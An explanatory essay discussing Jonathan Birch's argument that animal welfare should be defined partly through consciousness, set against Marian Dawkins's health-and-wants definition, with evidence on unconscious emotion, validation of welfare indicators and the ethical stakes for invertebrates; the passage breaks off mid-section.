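# Jonathan Birch on whether animal welfare should be defined in terms of consciousness

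## Three ways to define animal welfare

Animal welfare science studies how well or badly life goes for animals, mostly those that people keep on farms and in laboratories, zoos and homes. Its researchers disagree about what "welfare" means, and in particular about whether it refers to what animals consciously feel. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who led a 2021 review of the evidence for sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives, addresses this disagreement in *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?* The paper appeared online in *Philosophy of Science* in June 2022, as part of a Philosophy of Science Association symposium. Birch tentatively recommends that the field keep a single concept of welfare and define it partly in terms of consciousness. His main opponent is the Oxford biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who wants to leave consciousness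 out of the definition.

The field began with a public outcry over intensive farming. Duncan recounts in *Animal Welfare* (2019) that Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) attacked methods such as battery cages and veal crates, and that the British government responded by setting up a committee under Rogers Brambell. The committee reported in 1965 that there was cause for concern, that good evidence was often missing, and that anyone evaluating welfare had to consider what animals feel. Most scientists at the time measured stress instead. Duncan credits the American ethologist Donald Griffin, whose *The Question of Animal Awareness* came out in 1976, with making it acceptable to study feelings.

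How researchers define welfare determines what they measure. Fraser, Weary and colleagues (1997) give two examples in *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns*. A pig that breathes polluted air may develop lung damage without seeming to notice or mind. A calf that drinks from a bucket may get all the milk it needs and still have a strong, frustrated urge to suck. A researcher who equates welfare with biological functioning will examine the pig's lungs and pass over the calf, while one who equates it with feelings will do the reverse. Fraser and colleagues argue that no experiment can settle which definition is right, because any conception of welfare includes a judgement about what is better or worse for an animal.

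### Consciousness, sentience, affect and valence

"Consciousness" can mean being awake or responding to one's surroundings, and hardly anyone doubts that many animals are conscious in those ways. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in it, as there is when you smell coffee or stub a toe. There is nothing it feels like to be under a general anaesthetic. Birch would prefer a better definition, but thinks the best we can do is point to examples.

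"Sentience" sometimes means the capacity for any experience, as Browning and Birch note in *Animal sentience* (2022). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, it more often means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. This narrower sense matters most for welfare. A creature that saw colours but could neither enjoy nor mind anything would be conscious but not sentient in this sense.

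Affect covers emotional and motivational states such as fear and hunger, whether or not they are felt. A person who slips on the stairs may grab the rail with a pounding heart and notice the fright only a moment later. Calling the fright an affect leaves open whether the person felt it when they grabbed the rail. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state. For example, sweetness is positive for most people, and a burn is negative. Writers usually mean a felt character, but Dawkins's view needs a notion of valence that doesn't require feeling.

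### Broom, Duncan and Dawkins

In *Indicators of Poor Welfare* (1986), Donald Broom defined an individual's welfare as "its state as regards its attempts to cope with its environment". An animal has poor welfare if it fails to cope, or if coping takes a lot of time and energy. Signs of failure include early death, disease, slow growth and few surviving young. Researchers can detect the effort of coping from heart rate, adrenal hormones, self-injury and stereotypies, the repetitive movements common in confined animals. Because individuals cope in different ways, Broom wanted researchers to use a wide range of indicators. A good growth rate, for instance, does not prove that nothing is wrong.

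That 1986 sentence doesn't mention feelings. By 2008, Birch reports, Broom was adding that welfare includes health and "the extent of positive and negative feelings". Broom has kept to this broad view since. In *Language Should Reflect Biological Knowledge* (2025), he says that welfare includes every attempt to cope, and that saying "health and welfare" is a logical mistake because health is already part of welfare.

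Ian Duncan, of the University of Guelph in Canada, thinks that an animal's welfare depends only on its feelings. In 1993 he wrote that neither health, nor freedom from stress, nor fitness is necessary or sufficient for good welfare: "Welfare is dependent on what animals feel." He argued partly that a plant can be healthy or diseased and can function well or badly, yet it sounds odd to speak of its welfare, and he thought this was because plants don't feel. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Broom also denies that plants have welfare, and he does so without mentioning feelings. His reason is that coping, in his sense, requires a nervous system.

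Fraser and colleagues raise a different problem for Duncan's definition. Habitual smokers get pleasure and relief from cigarettes, and the lung damage may cause them little suffering for years. A strict feelings-based definition might then imply that smoking improves their welfare while harming their health, which is not how most people use the word "welfare". Duncan conceded that his definition produces such anomalies.

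Dawkins's definition has two parts. An animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants.

The three definitions can lead to different judgments about the same hen. Suppose she is in excellent health, but whenever the farmer walks through the shed she scrambles for the far wall and freezes there. All three scientists could call her welfare poor, Duncan because she feels afraid and Dawkins because she wants to get away and can't. Broom could cite both her fear and the strain of coping. If she scrambled and froze without feeling anything, Duncan would no longer see a welfare problem, but Dawkins's judgment would stay the same. Broom would consider her better off than a terrified hen, but still struggling with her surroundings. If she instead had a calm life and a slow, painless liver disease, Broom and Dawkins would count the disease against her welfare from the start, while Duncan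 would do so only once it made her feel ill.

Supporters of the three definitions can still run the same experiments. Because feelings are private, Duncan's *Science-based assessment of animal welfare* recommends indirect methods such as preference tests, in which an animal chooses between two or more options. Dawkins helped pioneer these tests. Duncan treats a hen's choice as evidence of how the hen feels, whereas Dawkins thinks it directly shows what the hen wants, which Dawkins counts as a component of the hen's welfare.

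### How Dawkins changed her mind

Dawkins once held a view close to Duncan's. In 1988 she wrote that anyone who cares about animal welfare cares about "the subjective feelings of animals", above all suffering and pain. Her methods already relied on observable behaviour. In *Behavioural deprivation* (1988) she proposed to measure how much an activity matters to an animal by how much the animal will do or give up to perform it. Her definition changed slowly. Dawkins (2005) still explained good welfare by comparison with humans, as good health together with generally positive emotions. In *The science of animal suffering* (2008) she defined positive and negative emotional states by what animals will work to get or to avoid, and added that these states may or may not come with subjective feelings. She defended a definition of welfare that does not refer to consciousness in her books *Why Animals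 Matter* (2012) and *The Science of Animal Welfare* (2021), and in *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017) she called her earlier view "mistaken".

One motive for defining welfare without consciousness was a worry about the science. In *Animal welfare and the paradox of animal consciousness* (2015), Dawkins says that welfare science has to deal with conscious feelings to cover what most people mean by welfare, but that consciousness is the hardest thing for biologists to study. Some of her colleagues see no problem. Others study the behavioural and physiological correlates of feeling, or expect better methods to emerge. Dawkins accepts that consciousness will probably stay out of reach for the foreseeable future and says that welfare science can manage without it.

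Dawkins also had a political motive. In *What Do Animals Want?*, an interview with the website Edge, Dawkins (2012) feared that climate change and the food supply would push animal welfare off the agenda. She thought that people unmoved by talk of animal feelings might still listen to evidence that healthier animals are good for their own health and their children's. She may well be right, but this is a point about persuasion, because a campaigner could follow her advice and still believe that welfare consists of feelings.

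### Health and what the animal wants

The health half of the definition covers injury and disease, and can also include lifespan and bodily damage from prolonged stress. In the Edge interview, Dawkins describes her study of about 2.7 million meat chickens, which producers kept at five different densities on commercial farms. Crowding clearly affected lameness and mortality only at the highest densities. Over most of the range, litter and air quality mattered far more.

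"What the animal wants" is shorthand for what it will choose, work for, or work to avoid. Dawkins found that hens from battery cages cared about space but rather more about having somewhere to scratch. Dawkins (2017) also cites an experiment by Jeffrey Rushen, in which sheep learned to avoid places where they had been sheared while immobilised with an electric current. They avoided these places much more than places where they had only been sheared. Results like these help researchers interpret measurements that are ambiguous on their own. "Stress" hormones rise when an animal meets a predator, but also when it expects food or sex, so a high reading shows only that the animal is preparing for action. To call the reading good or bad, a researcher has to know whether the animal is trying to approach something or get away from it.

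The definition needs to include both health and what animals want. Wants alone are not enough because they can conflict with health; as Dawkins remarks, children never want to go to the dentist. Health alone is not enough either, because animals evolved to act before harm arrives. Hunger sends an animal looking for food long before it starves, and fear makes it run before a predator touches it. In captivity, such motives can persist after they stop being useful. A migratory bird in an aviary may be well fed and safer than in the wild, yet in the migrating season it will spend hours fluttering against the bars.

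Birch defines the "wants" half more precisely. Nearly any animal, given options, will show some systematic preference. It will usually also be capable of some reinforcement learning, so that certain states make it more likely to repeat what it did and others less likely. Birch suggests using "positive valence" and "negative valence" to name these roles in preference and learning, whether or not the animal feels the states. He admits that this departs from normal usage. An animal then has good welfare if it is healthy and has many positively valenced states and few negatively valenced ones. How few is debatable, because animals also learn from negative states.

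The functional definition gets its appeal from an example in Dawkins's 2021 book, in which a bird keeps flying into the bars of its cage. The bird's welfare is clearly compromised, but it is much less clear that the bird consciously feels anything bad. Under the functional definition, an observer doesn't have to find out, because the bird is obviously in a state that drives it to escape. Dawkins concludes that a science of welfare should not make such an easy case difficult.

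The example supports Dawkins less than it first appears to if our judgement that the bird's welfare is poor already relies on a belief about its feelings. Fraser and colleagues observe that people who worry about confined pigs that persist in thwarted activities seem to presume that such animals suffer. We may be presuming the same about the bird.

Dawkins objects to defining welfare in terms of consciousness because nobody can yet establish that animals are conscious, but she does not deny that they are. In 2012 she said that ignorance about consciousness should open our eyes to the possibility that a great range of animals have it, perhaps including invertebrates, and in 2017 she repeated that she was not denying animal consciousness. Writing about her latest book on the website Rorotoko (2026), she says that she can accept that a dog is conscious, think it wrong to harm it and support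 laws to protect it, even though as a scientist she does not know for certain that it is.

### Two arguments that Birch rejects

Dawkins often appeals to what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain how brain activity could give rise to states that feel like something. Nobody has solved it even for humans. Dawkins infers that, since we don't understand what makes us conscious, we don't know what to look for in other species.

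Birch calls this too quick. If we had to solve the hard problem before we could have evidence of consciousness, we would have no evidence that other people are conscious either. But we do, because people say what they are experiencing, and the best explanation of their reports is usually that they are having the experience. Scientists can use these reports to study human consciousness without knowing how neurons produce feelings. For Birch, the useful question is whether signs other than speech can support a similar science of animals, and the existence of the hard problem doesn't settle this either way. A sceptic may answer that animals lack speech, but that objection is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't depend on the hard problem.

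Dawkins also points to the disagreement among scientists who study human consciousness. Some favour global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. Others favour integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integration within a system. Supporters of different theories also tend to associate consciousness with different brain areas. Birch replies that disagreement about the nature of something is no reason to leave it out of a definition of welfare. Dawkins's own definition is based on health and preference, and there is plenty of disagreement about the nature of both.

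The reply works against an objection based only on disagreement, though the parallel is imperfect. A vet and a farmer can agree that a cow is lame even while philosophers argue about what health is, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell conscious fear from unconscious fear in an animal. Birch treats this difficulty as the basis of Dawkins's best argument, which starts from experiments in which people respond emotionally to pictures they have not consciously seen.

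## What experiments show about unconscious emotion and welfare measures

Birch calls this argument the challenge from unconscious affect. In his reconstruction it goes roughly like this:

1. We should define animal welfare so that scientists can validate welfare indicators with high confidence, using the methods they have now.
2. Scientists have no reliable way to tell conscious from unconscious affect in animals.
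3. Without one, they can't validate indicators with high confidence if welfare means conscious affect.
4. So we should not define welfare in terms of conscious affect.

Validating an indicator means showing that it tracks what researchers want to measure. Suppose a farmer wants to use the pitch of a pig's squeals to measure distress. If "distress" means a state that makes the pig try to escape, the farmer can compare the squeals with the pig's escape attempts. That comparison isn't enough if "distress" means a feeling, because an unfelt state might cause both the squeals and the escape attempts.

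The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is most damaging to Duncan's definition, which counts only feelings. Under Broom's definition, researchers could still validate measures of disease and coping, but not of the feelings that Broom also includes. Birch gives the first premise less weight than Dawkins does because he thinks a definition must also capture why welfare matters. The second premise is a serious concern because a large body of experiments suggests that human emotional reactions don't always come with feelings.

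### Reactions to unseen faces

In a typical experiment, a researcher flashes an angry or happy face on a screen for 10 or 20 milliseconds and immediately covers it with another picture. This technique, called backward masking, usually keeps people from noticing the face. Birch reports that unseen faces can still make people sweat, which researchers detect as a change in the skin's electrical conductance. The reaction tends to be weaker when people see the face, perhaps because other parts of the brain then reduce it.

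These reactions can influence judgement too. In 2013, Lapate and colleagues found that stronger skin responses to fearful faces went with less liking for neutral faces, but only when people hadn't consciously seen the fearful ones. *On the Use of the Perceptual Awareness Scale in Response Priming Research* (2025) describes the effects of masked stimuli as reliable in several areas, including evaluation.

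Other evidence comes from blindsight, a rare condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can use information from it. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, mentions a patient who reported being blind across the whole field but walked down a long corridor and avoided the obstacles. In affective blindsight, the information is emotional. Some patients can guess better than chance whether an unseen face is happy or angry. Hamm, Weike and colleagues (2003), in *Affective blindsight*, describe a man with complete cortical blindness who still learned to fear a visual cue.

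The results vary between studies. According to the review *Right Hemisphere Dominance for Unconscious Emotionally Salient Stimuli*, patients in one series typically did no better than chance when they guessed the expressions of faces in their blind field. But a fearful face there, unlike a happy or neutral one, sped up their responses to a face they could see.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his collaborators explain such findings with a two-system model. One pathway runs below the cortex and activates what they call defensive survival circuits, which can produce a bodily reaction to a threat without conscious experience. The feeling of fear depends on a separate pathway through the cortex. LeDoux used to call the threat-detecting circuits the "fear" system. Dawkins quotes him saying that this was a mistake, because people assume that a fear system exists to produce the feeling of fear.

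Dawkins argues more generally that because humans can produce the same behaviour consciously or unconsciously, similar behaviour in an animal doesn't show which way the animal is producing it. People breathe without thinking about it but can also take conscious control, and a pianist who once attended to every finger later plays automatically. Brains also differ between species. In primates, one area of the cortex identifies a taste and a later one registers how pleasant it is, but rodents lack this clear separation. A rat and a person may therefore learn the same response to a flavour using quite different circuits.

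### Doubts about the human evidence

Some researchers doubt that the pictures are really invisible. A person who glimpses something faint may say that they saw nothing because they aren't sure. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters (2020), in *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, used a task that removes this bias and found no such evidence. Blindsight itself may sometimes be very poor conscious vision. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, came to favour that explanation for one patient after replicating the usual findings.

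Birch's own doubt applies even if the pictures are unseen. An unseen face might activate the amygdala, a structure below the cortex that responds to threats. The person might then feel a flicker of fear, which might make them sweat. They would be aware of the emotion but not its cause. This is plausible because, as the review *Amygdala Response to Emotional Stimuli without Awareness* points out, people with pathological anxiety often seem to notice changes in their bodies without knowing what caused them.

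Anders, Birbaumer and colleagues found some support for this possibility in *Parietal somatosensory association cortex mediates affective blindsight* (2004). They presented a visual stimulus in the blind field of partially blind patients, before and after pairing it with something unpleasant. After the pairing, the patients reported more negative feelings, and activity rose in areas of the cortex that represent the state of the body. This activity predicted how bad a patient felt and how strongly the patient startled. Anders, Eippert and colleagues later scanned nine such patients for *When seeing outweighs feeling*. According to the science blog MindBlog (2009), threats in the blind field again produced negative feelings along with bodily changes, but the feelings matched the bodily changes less closely when the patients could see the threat.

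People without brain damage may also feel something when shown masked stimuli. The review *Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing* describes an experiment by Katkin and colleagues in which one of two masked stimuli predicted an electric shock. Some participants who were good at sensing their own heartbeat could tell well above chance whether a shock was coming, perhaps because they noticed their bodies reacting.

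Bornemann, Winkielman and van der Meer (2012), in *Can you feel what you do not see?*, tested this idea more directly and got the opposite result. They flashed emotional and neutral faces at students for 10 or 20 milliseconds, covered each with a mask, and asked which kind of face had appeared. They told one group to rely on their feelings and facial twitches, told another to look hard at the screen, and gave a third no advice. Sensors showed that the students frowned most after angry faces and least after happy ones. Yet the group told to use their feelings did no better, getting 57.7% right, against 56.1% for the group told to look hard and 57.1% for the group given no advice.

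This is weak evidence that the reactions were unfelt. In a questionnaire afterwards, only 4 of the 19 students in the feelings group mentioned using their feelings or facial movements. Birch concludes that only four tried. The question was open-ended, so others may have tried without saying so, but the experimenters themselves suspect that many ignored the instruction. Even a student who felt every twitch of the frowning muscle would have gained little from it, because when Bornemann and colleagues used a basic rule to classify the faces from that muscle alone, they got only 51.6% right.

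None of these findings refutes LeDoux. Anders and colleagues show that a reaction to an unseen stimulus can come with a feeling, and that feeling was associated with activity in the cortex, as one would expect from the two-system model. Whether the reaction ever occurs without any feeling is still an open question.

### Why the model need only be credible

Birch considers the evidence for the two-system model suggestive but not overwhelming. He thinks it is still a problem, because the argument is about what researchers can validate with high confidence. Dawkins only needs to show that nobody can rule out that a hen's fear might be unfelt and rely on something like the unconscious pathway in humans. The worry grows with evolutionary distance from humans. Birds, fish and invertebrates have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, so they either lack the conscious pathway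 or have evolved another route to the same result.

How serious this problem is depends on the animal and on how much confidence the first premise requires. If there were a one in fifty chance that a dog's yelps are unfelt, a vet could still treat yelping as a well-validated sign of pain for most purposes. But nobody could treat a crab's defensive reactions that way if the chance that they are unfelt were one in two. Birch doesn't offer such numbers, but his argument is clearly stronger for crabs than for dogs.

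A character in Birch's 2025 dialogue, a moderate who thinks scientists can study animal consciousness, would put the chance that dogs' emotions are unfelt very low. The character says that blindsight is an abnormality, that there's no reason to think unfelt emotions generally drive human behaviour, and that it is speculative to suppose they exist at all. Explaining a dog's excitement by an unfelt counterpart would then mean inventing a special explanation for animals. This argument is a good reason to believe that dogs have feelings. It is less useful for assessing a particular welfare indicator, because a dog that feels excitement might still show some reactions that it doesn't feel.

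One can also accept the challenge without accepting Dawkins's definition. Birch notes that Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, raise the same problem for animal welfare science but don't propose removing consciousness from the definition of welfare.

### Judgement bias and costly choices

The judgement bias test is a popular way to measure an animal's mood. Researchers first train the animal to respond differently to two tones of different pitch, one that signals food and one that signals something unpleasant, such as a burst of white noise. They then play a tone halfway between the two. They call the animal "optimistic" if it responds as it would to the food tone, and "pessimistic" if it responds as it would to the other. Dawkins likes the test because it can detect the effects of a living environment even after the animal has left it, but she objects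 to the labels, which suggest that the test reveals a conscious state.

Under Dawkins's definition, researchers can validate the test with methods they already have. They can find out which housing animals prefer, keep some animals in it and others in housing they like less, and compare the two groups. Several studies have found the expected difference, with animals from the less preferred housing more likely to treat the middle tone as a sign of something bad. Under Duncan's definition, the same studies show only that judgement bias is correlated with preference, not whether either reflects a feeling. Broom could use the result as evidence about how well the animals cope, but would face Duncan's problem in drawing conclusions about their feelings.

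Browning and Birch report that bees also show judgement bias, becoming "pessimistic" after being shaken and "optimistic" after unexpectedly receiving a drop of sugar. Anyone who treats judgement bias as proof of felt moods in rats has to accept felt moods in bees or explain why bees are different.

Some preference tests require an animal to work for something or put up with something unpleasant to get it. For example, experimenters gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were less likely to leave good shells. This is hard to explain as a simple reflex, because a reflex to shock should not depend on the shell's quality. The crabs' behaviour seems to reflect both how bad the shock is and how good the shell is.

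For Dawkins, such a test comes close to measuring welfare itself, because what an animal will do or give up to get something shows how much it wants it. Researchers still have to check that the animal understands its options and that its choice isn't bad for its health. For Duncan, they also have to show that the animal feels better when it gets what it chose. Human experiments give some reason for caution about inferring feelings from behaviour. Bornemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which unseen happy and angry faces changed how much people drank of an unfamiliar beverage, although they reported no change in mood. Dawkins also cites evidence that wanting and liking can involve unconscious processes in humans.

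The case that an animal has feelings is stronger when its behaviour involves a drug whose effects people can describe. Dawkins mentions that arthritic rats seek out drugs that relieve pain in humans. The obvious explanation is that the rats are in pain and the drug makes them feel better. Dawkins uses this finding only as evidence of what the rats want.

Dawkins goes further. In 2008 she wrote that health and what animals want are "the definition of welfare against which others can be validated". Being chased by a predator is natural, for example, but a researcher can check whether an animal would ever choose it. By this standard, if hens ignore a new perch and are no healthier for having it, the perch has not improved their welfare, even if the farmer meant it to.

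This is an advantage for anyone running a farm or a zoo, but it comes partly from how Dawkins defines welfare. She can use animals' preferences to validate judgement bias as a welfare measure because her definition already includes preferences. Duncan could accept all her results and still ask whether the animals feel anything.

### Can researchers validate measures of feeling?

Heather Browning, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, thinks indicators of animals' feelings can be validated. The usual way to validate an indicator is to measure it alongside the thing it indicates and see whether they change together. Researchers can't do this with an animal's feelings, because they can't measure them directly. In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (2023), she proposes four steps instead and illustrates them with an experiment on goats by Briefer and colleagues.

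The researchers begin with a plausible assumption about what makes an animal feel better or worse, for instance that a goat feels worse when it can see food but can't reach it. They then vary the access to food and look for signs such as changes in the goat's ear position, calls or heart rate. Next, they repeat the test with a different assumption, for instance that isolation from other goats feels bad. If the same signs appear, hunger alone can't explain them, and welfare is the most likely link between the two situations. Finally, they use the signs that passed these tests to check new ones.

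The method relies on independent tests being unlikely to go wrong in the same way. It catches many errors. For example, the isolation test will show if a goat's ears droop only because it is staring at a bucket. But Browning doesn't discuss unconscious affect, and repetition does little to rule it out. Hunger and isolation could both put a goat into an unfelt negative state that changes its ears and calls. Using either test to measure feelings means assuming that the state is felt, and Browning says that the tests should not share a doubtful assumption. As it stands, the goat experiment is better evidence that ears and calls measure welfare in Dawkins's sense than that they measure feelings.

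For her last step, Browning discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp to give animals drugs that people report increase joy or sadness, and to see how the animals' play or calls change. This improves on the goat experiment by tying the indicator to human reports of feeling. It still assumes that the drug affects the animal's feelings as it does people's, and not just the unconscious processes that accompany them. That assumption is reasonable for a monkey, less reasonable for a chicken, and close to a guess for a crab.

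### Looking for conscious perception in monkeys

Another response to the second premise is to look for behaviour that people show only when they are conscious of something. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, tried this with rhesus monkeys. They first tested 36 people on a game in which a star appeared at one of two treasure chests and the reward was always in the other. When the star stayed on the screen long enough to see, people quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When it flashed for 17 or 33 milliseconds behind a mask, they said they saw nothing and did worse than chance, because the star drew them towards the wrong side. The monkeys likewise learned to use the visible star, but with the brief one they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials.

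Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys probably have both conscious and unconscious vision. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the reasoning circular, since the question was whether an animal that responds like a human also has experiences like a human's. That seems too harsh. The experimenters assume that what separates conscious from unconscious vision in people also separates them in a fairly close relative. This assumption may be false, but it doesn't presuppose that monkeys are conscious.

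The psychologist Robert Hampton makes a better objection in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* (2021). He asks why anyone should need consciousness to look away from a star, when people can learn grammar and complex motor skills unconsciously. Without a theory of what consciousness does, he argues, the similarity between monkeys and humans remains a correlation. Hampton also points out that earlier experiments had found the same kind of result. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex behaved much like people with blindsight, failing to report a stimulus but still indicating where it was.

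Browning and Birch suggest a way to rely less on any single task. People find several kinds of learning easier when they perceive a stimulus consciously. One is trace conditioning, in which a tone ends before a puff of air hits the eye and the learner must connect the two across the gap. Honeybees can do a version with smells, though that alone proves little. But if an animal had many such abilities, and they all depended on one distinctive kind of processing, that processing would be a strong candidate for the basis of conscious perception in that species.

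So far this work is mostly about perception, especially vision, whereas the challenge to welfare science is about affect. Visual masking can keep people from consciously seeing a face while leaving the brain's response to it partly intact, and people can confirm that they didn't see it. Browning and Birch say that no equivalent technique exists for affect. Researchers can't reliably remove a person's feeling of fear while leaving the rest of the fear response in place, so they don't know which behaviours would disappear with the feeling, or which to look for in a frightened hen.

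## The ethical argument for keeping consciousness in the definition

Dawkins's definition lets researchers validate welfare measures without finding out what an animal feels. Birch thinks this advantage does not justify a definition that also covers states that may hardly matter ethically.

Birch starts from the purpose of animal welfare science. David Fraser, borrowing a term from Liora Salter, calls the field a "mandated science", meaning that society expects it to inform policy and improve animals' lives. A ministry that asks whether a new cage is bad for hens, for example, wants to know whether to restrict it. Birch infers that "welfare" should name something that deserves high ethical priority and limits how we may treat animals, a requirement he calls normative aptness. Like Fraser and colleagues, he thinks that choosing a definition of welfare requires a value judgement.

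Birch thinks Dawkins's definition fails because it treats felt and unfelt states alike. He holds that a state an animal doesn't feel matters ethically either not at all or far less than one it does feel. This principle follows from hedonic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and from Christine Korsgaard's version of Kantian ethics, which also gives experience a central role. Birch doesn't rest the principle on either theory, because he finds it more plausible than any particular theory.

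### A paramecium and a crab

Birch's example is *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system. When it meets a strong salt solution or acetic acid, it backs away and swims off in another direction, or shoots out tiny defensive threads. It can therefore have negative valence, in a sense that doesn't require consciousness, and it can also be healthy or unhealthy. But Birch says that someone who ignores these states does nothing wrong, or at worst does something far less grave than ignoring the states of a conscious animal.

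Dawkins could reply that she is defining animal welfare and that a paramecium isn't an animal. She could add that backing away from acid doesn't show that a paramecium can learn, and learning is part of what Birch means by valence. But these replies don't solve the problem, because some animals with simple nervous systems may learn and still feel nothing.

Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022) argue in *All living organisms are sentient* that even the simplest single-celled organisms have valenced experiences. If they are right, Birch chose a bad example, but his principle is unaffected, because the paramecium's states would then matter for the reason he gives.

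A bigger weakness of the example is that a paramecium differs from a hen in almost every way. We may be indifferent to the paramecium because it is tiny and simple rather than because it feels nothing. A patient under a general anaesthetic is a better test. The patient's heart may speed up when the surgeon cuts, but most people would think this matters far less than the pain of the same cut without the anaesthetic. The person and the wound are the same in both cases, and the main difference is the feeling. This supports Birch's principle, at least for beings that are conscious at other times.

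The principle has practical consequences for invertebrates. When Birch wrote the paper, British and EU law protected octopuses and other cephalopods in scientific experiments but not elsewhere. Switzerland had recently banned boiling crabs and lobsters alive, and in 2021 Birch's team recommended that Britain do the same. Birch says the team's review led the government to include octopuses, crabs and lobsters in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act recognised them as sentient, but no ban on live boiling had followed by the time the paper appeared. According to LSE, the review's recommendation against octopus farming later contributed to bans in Washington State and California.

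Dawkins's definition is little help in deciding which invertebrates the law should protect. Boiling water injures a crab, and the crab tries to get out, so by that definition its welfare is poor whether or not it feels anything. The same could be true of a mealworm. A government deciding which to protect has to ask whether each animal can suffer.

Dawkins agrees that this question matters. In a February 2026 piece for Rorotoko, she says that what people eat, how they control pests and whether they keep animals in zoos all depend on which animals they think are conscious. So she could propose that governments first ask which animals are conscious, then use health and wants to assess how those animals are doing. That would address the mealworm case without including consciousness in the definition.

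It wouldn't fully answer Birch, because a conscious animal may react to some things without feeling them. Suppose a lobster still pulls its legs away from heat after a fishmonger has stunned it. A regulator comparing methods of stunning needs to know whether the lobster feels the heat, and can't tell from the movement alone.

Dawkins also doubts that appealing to feelings is the best way to protect animals, and said in the Edge interview that it was "not good for animals" to rest the ethical case on proving something that has baffled people for years. If governments had to wait for proof that lobsters feel pain, cooks could keep boiling them indefinitely. But Birch wants scientists to tell governments which methods carry a high risk of suffering, without waiting for proof.

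### Do unfelt states matter less?

Biocentrists, who think all living things have moral standing, would reject the claim that unfelt states have no ethical significance. *Near and Dear?* (Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich, 2024) cites the philosopher Paul Taylor, who held that every living thing has a good of its own. On that view, someone who farms insects in conditions that cripple them may be doing wrong even if the insects feel nothing. But a biocentrist could still accept that unfelt states matter less. As Arndt and colleagues note, one can give every creature moral standing and still put some creatures' interests first when interests conflict.

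Arndt and colleagues agree with Birch about the word "welfare". They would not call Dawkins's concept a welfare concept, because it leaves out sentience. For animals that aren't sentient, they recommend a concept of integrity. An animal has integrity if it is whole, has the balance typical of its species, and can sustain itself in a suitable environment. People can damage an animal's integrity without the animal noticing. If this approach works, we can recognize duties to insects that feel nothing without saying they have welfare.

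François Kammerer makes a more radical objection in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022). He argues that if materialism about the mind is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important ethically. For a materialist, felt and unfelt fear differ physically, in what the brain is doing, and one can ask why that difference should matter so much morally. It still might, since the difference between a living body and a corpse is also physical and matters a great deal.

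A person who thinks welfare consists of getting what one wants might also reject Birch's premise, and some philosophers argue on similar grounds that AI systems without consciousness could have welfare. By contrast, Leonard Dung assumes in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing* (2023) that how well most animals' lives go depends mainly on their conscious experience. He argues that some features of experience contribute more than others, and that for ethical purposes we can ignore some of them.

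### What people count as welfare

A definition can also be judged by whether it fits how people use the word. In *'More than a feeling'*, Robbins, Franks and von Keyserlingk (2018) recruited 502 people in the United States through an online work platform. Each read one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee called Sally. In two, she lived in the jungle with six other chimpanzees, foraged for food, was healthy and had many offspring. In the other two, she lived alone in a research facility, waited for people to bring her food, was in poor health and had never had offspring. For each setting, one version said experts had found that she felt excellent almost all the time, and the other that she felt terrible.

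The participants then rated Sally's welfare from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). The researchers left out 29 people, some of whom couldn't believe the description of her feelings, and analysed 473 responses. Sally scored about 6.4 when she felt excellent in the jungle and about 2.1 when she felt terrible in the laboratory.

The two mixed cases are more informative. Participants gave Sally 4.02 when she felt terrible in the jungle, but only 2.94 when she felt excellent in the laboratory. They also rated her quality of life higher in the jungle (4.08 against 2.76) and agreed more strongly that her life was worth living (5.32 against 3.46). The gap was smaller for "well-being" (3.70 against 3.24). Her surroundings even affected how happy people thought she was. When she felt excellent, they rated her happiness at about 6.4 in the jungle and 4.0 in the laboratory.

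These ratings count against Duncan's definition as an account of ordinary usage, but feelings did matter to the participants. Feeling excellent instead of terrible raised Sally's welfare score by about 2.5 points in the jungle and 0.9 in the laboratory. A broad definition like Broom's fits this pattern better than one based only on feelings.

The study is less useful for choosing between Birch and Dawkins, because Sally was conscious in all four descriptions. To test their disagreement, researchers would need to describe a Sally who struggles to escape from her cage but feels nothing.

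The study also varied several things at once. Sally had better health, more company and more freedom in the jungle, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these differences mattered to participants. They may have thought that a lonely chimpanzee on mood-altering drugs doesn't really have what she wants. Robbins and colleagues say that their results are compatible with theories based on desires. They also admit that participants may not have imagined the same amount of pleasure in both settings.

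Robbins and colleagues think ordinary usage is relevant because welfare science is a mandated science. They have a point, since a scientist who measured only pleasure could mislead shoppers who take "high welfare" on a packet of eggs to mean that the hens were healthy and lived naturally. But we can't learn what we owe to animals from ordinary usage. People may rate Sally's life in the jungle highly because they like the idea of a natural life, even though she feels terrible there.

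### Should scientists use two concepts of welfare?

If one definition makes welfare easier to measure and another better captures why it matters, scientists could keep both. They could call Dawkins's concept "functional welfare" and Duncan's "experienced welfare". A researcher might then report that a new perch had improved hens' functional welfare and leave open whether the hens felt better. Birch takes this proposal seriously but advises against it, because he thinks a similar move did more harm than good in the study of human consciousness.

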